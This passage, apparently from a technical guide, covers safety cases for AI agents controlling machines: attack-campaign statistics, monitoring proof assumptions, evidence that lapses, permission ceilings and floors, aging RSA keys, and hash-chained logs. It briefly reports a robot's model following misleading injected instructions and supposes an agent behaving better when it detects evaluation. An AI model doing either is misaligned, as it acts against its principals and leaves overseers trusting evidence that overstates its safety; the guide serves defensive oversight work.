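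The excavator's automated attackers made 5,120 attempts without beating the full method, and the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.06 per cent on their success rate. But each attempt built on the answers to earlier ones, so it is better to count whole campaigns. Sixteen campaigns of 256 attempts each failed. If they were independent, the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed could be as high as 17 per cent.

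Both bounds apply only to attacks like those the researchers tried. Plugging a laptop into a maintenance port is a different kind of attack, so even a large number of rejected messages is no evidence of whether the port is secure.

The same arithmetic applies to an operating record. If 50 robots run for two years without an unauthorised movement, the rate is probably below 3 per 100 robot-years, which could still mean up to 1.5 a year across the fleet. This assumes that staff would have noticed such a movement and that the robots, their software and the threat stayed the same.

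### Turning a proof's assumptions into alarms

Most assumptions behind a proof about an authorisation gate can fail without any visible sign, so the safety case should include monitoring for each one. The assumptions below come mainly from the proofs for the hospital robot and the excavator.

| Assumption | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| Signing keys stay secret. | The security chip holding a key counts the signatures it makes. If the gate has accepted more than that, someone has a copy. |
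| Nobody can forge a signature or find two messages with the same fingerprint. | The algorithms and key lengths in use, compared with the latest published attacks. |
| The clock is right. | Its difference from an independent time source, with an alarm well inside the gate's tolerance. |
| The sensors are right. | Disagreement between instruments that work differently, such as a level gauge and a calculation from inflow and outflow. |
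| No other path leads to the actuators. | Movements reported by position sensors, matched with the commands the gate approved. |
| The record of used missions never reverts to an older copy. | A counter on another machine that only goes up, checked after every restart. |
| The installed gate behaves like the proved model. | A checksum of its software and policy, and a harmless forbidden command each day that it must refuse. |
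| The gate rechecks a moving machine's permission on time. | The longest gap between checks, because an average would hide one long pause. |

Matching movements with approved commands is probably the most useful of these, because it works even when nobody knows how an intruder got in. If the reservoir's outlet valve moved 41 times overnight and the gate approved 40 movements, one movement happened without the gate's approval. The cause could be a contractor's laptop or a technician turning the handwheel. Staff therefore have to record local operation, or it will cause false alarms and they will learn to ignore them.

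Each monitor also has to be independent of what it checks. For example, a gate that checks its clock against the server that sets the clock will not detect an error in the server's time.

Proofs also go out of date when the software changes. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change to a robot's software often does not trigger a new verification, so the evidence may no longer match the claim. In the paper's method, engineers write each requirement in a restricted form of English. Tools translate it into a formal statement, check it against a model of the software and put the result into the assurance case.

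When the model changes, the tools can repeat all this automatically, but a person still has to rewrite any requirement that has changed. The team applied the method to four systems, including a mail delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. Repeating a proof will detect a change in the modelled logic, but not a cable that somebody has run around the gate.

### Changes that void evidence

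Evidence in a safety case can be wrong from the start, or it can become outdated when the machine changes. Outdated evidence is easy to miss because nothing in the file looks incorrect.

A new model version mainly affects evidence about how often the agent proposes bad commands. In the hospital robot's trials with fixed attacks, one model followed the misleading instruction 18 per cent of the time and the other 83 per cent. If a gate misses 1 bad command in 100, it would let through about four and a half times as many after a change from the first model to the second. Test results for a gate with fixed rules should remain valid after the change, provided the new model's commands reach the gate in a format it translates correctly.

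A new tool can combine with every tool the agent already has. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs of tools, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. Each new pair needs the same check for dangerous combinations that the original policy received.

A change to the site can invalidate physical evidence even if every credential stays the same. The warehouse robot described earlier needs 0.95 metres to stop. If a new floor coating halves its braking rate, it needs 1.40 metres, and a permission based on the old distance is no longer safe.

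A disclosed flaw, such as those in the Unitree robots, can undermine the evidence for every machine of the same model at once. A penetration test from the month before still accurately records what the testers tried, but it no longer supports the claim that strangers cannot get in.

A departed employee's account can make an access review out of date within hours. If 20 people leave a company each year and their accounts stay open for 30 days on average, the number of live accounts belonging to former staff is about

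20 × 30/365 ≈ 1.6

at any moment. Closing accounts within a day reduces this to 0.05. The company also has to find the agents, leases and scheduled jobs that still run on the former employee's authority, and change any password that person shared.

Loba and colleagues want a safety argument's life cycle to include mechanisms that monitor and update it after deployment. A practical first step is to record, beside each piece of evidence, the facts it depends on, such as the model version, the tool list, the floor surface and the staff list. Software can then flag the evidence when one of those facts changes.

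### Shrinking an agent's authority when evidence lapses

A flag in a file does not restrain a machine. In November 2026 an independent researcher proposed connecting the evidence directly to the agent's permissions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a system that works in five steps:

1. The principal sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do.
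2. Software decides which evidence counts at the moment.
3. That evidence supports claims, such as "this agent can trade safely without supervision".
4. A policy turns the supported claims into the agent's current permission, which can never exceed the ceiling.
5. If the permission changes, the system raises a version number, the authority epoch, to cancel earlier approvals.

In the second step, a piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

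Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings. A test report is valid while it is genuine and unexpired. It is applicable only while present conditions match those the test covered. The warehouse robot's braking test would therefore stay valid after the new floor coating but cease to be applicable.

Shajari tested the idea only in simulated trading. The agent had a ceiling of 30,000 dollars per order, and the policy initially let it place live orders of up to 10,000 dollars by itself. When the simulated market entered conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered, the policy lowered the limit to 1,000 dollars. The agent could then only propose orders in a practice environment, although its model, tools and credentials had not changed. It regained permission to place live orders when the market returned to conditions that the evaluation had covered.

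In another test, the gate rejected an order that had been approved before such a change but arrived after it, so the order never reached the simulated broker. Replacing the agent's model also reduced the agent's authority, although the paper does not give the new limits. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended. With the same evidence, a policy that tolerated more risk still allowed live orders of up to 5,000 dollars, so people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

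These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would prevent losses. The system can respond only to changes that somebody listed as relevant and that a monitor detects. If nobody recorded that the braking test depends on the floor, the system will not respond to a new floor coating. Shajari also acknowledges that the tests did not cover forged or suppressed evidence. An agent that can tell when it is being evaluated might behave better then than in service, so even genuine, current evidence could overstate its safety.

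A crane that loses its permission may still have to set down a load, so a machine's permission needs a floor as well as a ceiling:

F ⊆ E ⊆ C

where C is the ceiling, E is the current permission and F is the set of actions that bring the machine to a safe state. If the water company replaced its outlet main, the reservoir agent might lose the right to choose valve positions. It would keep the right to close the valve slowly, and could still suggest positions to the duty operator. The gate should also check an action in F against the machine's present state without rejecting it for carrying an old epoch number.

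### Signatures that age

Many machines stay in service longer than the cryptography protecting them stays secure. RSA, a widely used signature scheme, is secure only while nobody can factor the large number in the public key into its two primes. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the public record for factoring such numbers rose from 829 bits to 862 and then, 16 days later, to 896.

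Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, set the second record using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, which anyone can check by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

The cost of the best public method for ordinary computers grows roughly as

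exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. By this estimate, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard as the September record. That means some 900 GPU-years, or about ten months on the same number of GPUs. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to make both forging 1,024-bit signatures and factoring the keys cheaper, as Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports. A plant whose controllers accept updates signed with a 1,024-bit key should no longer count that signature as protection against a well-funded attacker.

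RSA keys of 2,048 bits remain secure. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one is about 35 billion times as hard as the September record, so faster hardware alone will not break it. The danger over a machine's lifetime is a better factoring method or a large quantum computer. The site lists 2030 as NIST's date for deprecating these keys and 2035 for disallowing them. A pumping station commissioned today with a 25-year life would run until 2051, 16 years after the keys are due to be disallowed.

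*I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes a 512-bit key that the Netscape browser trusted in March 1999. Somebody factored another 512-bit number later that year, and Netscape removed the key in 2002. McPherrin has now factored the key on a desktop computer. Browser users only had to install a new version to stop trusting the key, but a controller that still trusted such a key would accept a certificate from anyone who factored it.

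Replacing keys takes time, which the safety case has to include. If forging becomes practical at time F and the replacement takes R, the work must start before

F − R

A company that can visit two of its 200 unmanned stations a week needs almost two years to reach them all. Nobody knows F, so the owner has to work from a published deadline and start earlier if the records move faster than expected. Some devices also store the key that checks updates in memory that nobody can change. Anyone who learns to forge that key's signatures can install software on the device, and the owner cannot lock them out, so before ordering the machine, buyers should ask how to replace the key.

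The new algorithm also has to suit the machine. ML-DSA, a US standard signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature, compared with 64 for Ed25519, the scheme the hospital robot uses. On a 9,600-bit-per-second radio link, the longer signature takes two seconds to send instead of a twentieth of a second. That would use up much of the five seconds for which the pumping station's commands are valid, so the station might sign only at the start of each session.

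### Logs that show who authorised a motion

Suppose the job that the water company's agent left with the station's scheduler opens valve 3 at 02:00 and floods a cellar. A log that records only the sender would blame the scheduler. To trace the movement back to a person, the log needs:

- the measured movement, with its start, end and any interruption
- the exact command, both as the agent wrote it and as the gate translated it
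- the agent's instance, its model version and the device it ran on
- the principal, and every delegation between the principal and the command
- the version of the permission in force, and whether anyone had revoked it
- the sensor readings that the gate relied on, and their age
- the gate's decision and the reason for it, including refusals
- any human approval, with what the approver saw
- any override, local operation or change of key switch
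- the time by the machine's clock, and that clock's known error

Each scheduled job also has to carry the identifier of the original grant, because an investigator cannot reliably add that connection afterwards.

An intruder may try to rewrite the log. In the hospital robot's design, each record includes a fingerprint of the one before:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the new record, H is the function that computes the fingerprint and ‖ means "joined to". Changing one record alters every later fingerprint. This does not stop someone from deleting the whole log or building a new chain, so the gate regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a separate trusted service. If a station handles 50 commands a second and does this once a minute, an intruder could rewrite up to 3,000 recent records undetected. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest that a high-risk machine might do it after every privileged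 action.

The machine should also promptly send the log itself elsewhere, since a factory reset like the one at the Polish power plant would erase a local copy. At 500 bytes a record, 50 commands a second produce about 2 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store but may be too much for a remote station's radio link. The station could send the fingerprints and the records of unusual events immediately, and a technician could collect the rest during a visit.

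The signatures on a log become weaker evidence as their keys age. In 2045, someone who can forge a signature from 2027 could add a command to the log that nobody gave. Fingerprints of the log that an outside service stored in 2027 would still expose the forgery, provided the fingerprint function had remained secure and the service had kept its records safe.

Chaining protects only what the gate recorded, and neither Shajari nor Chepuri and Srivastava tested whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from their logs. An owner can test this with a simple monthly check. Someone picks a movement at random from the position sensors' records and asks a colleague who was not on shift to use only the logs to name the person who authorised it.
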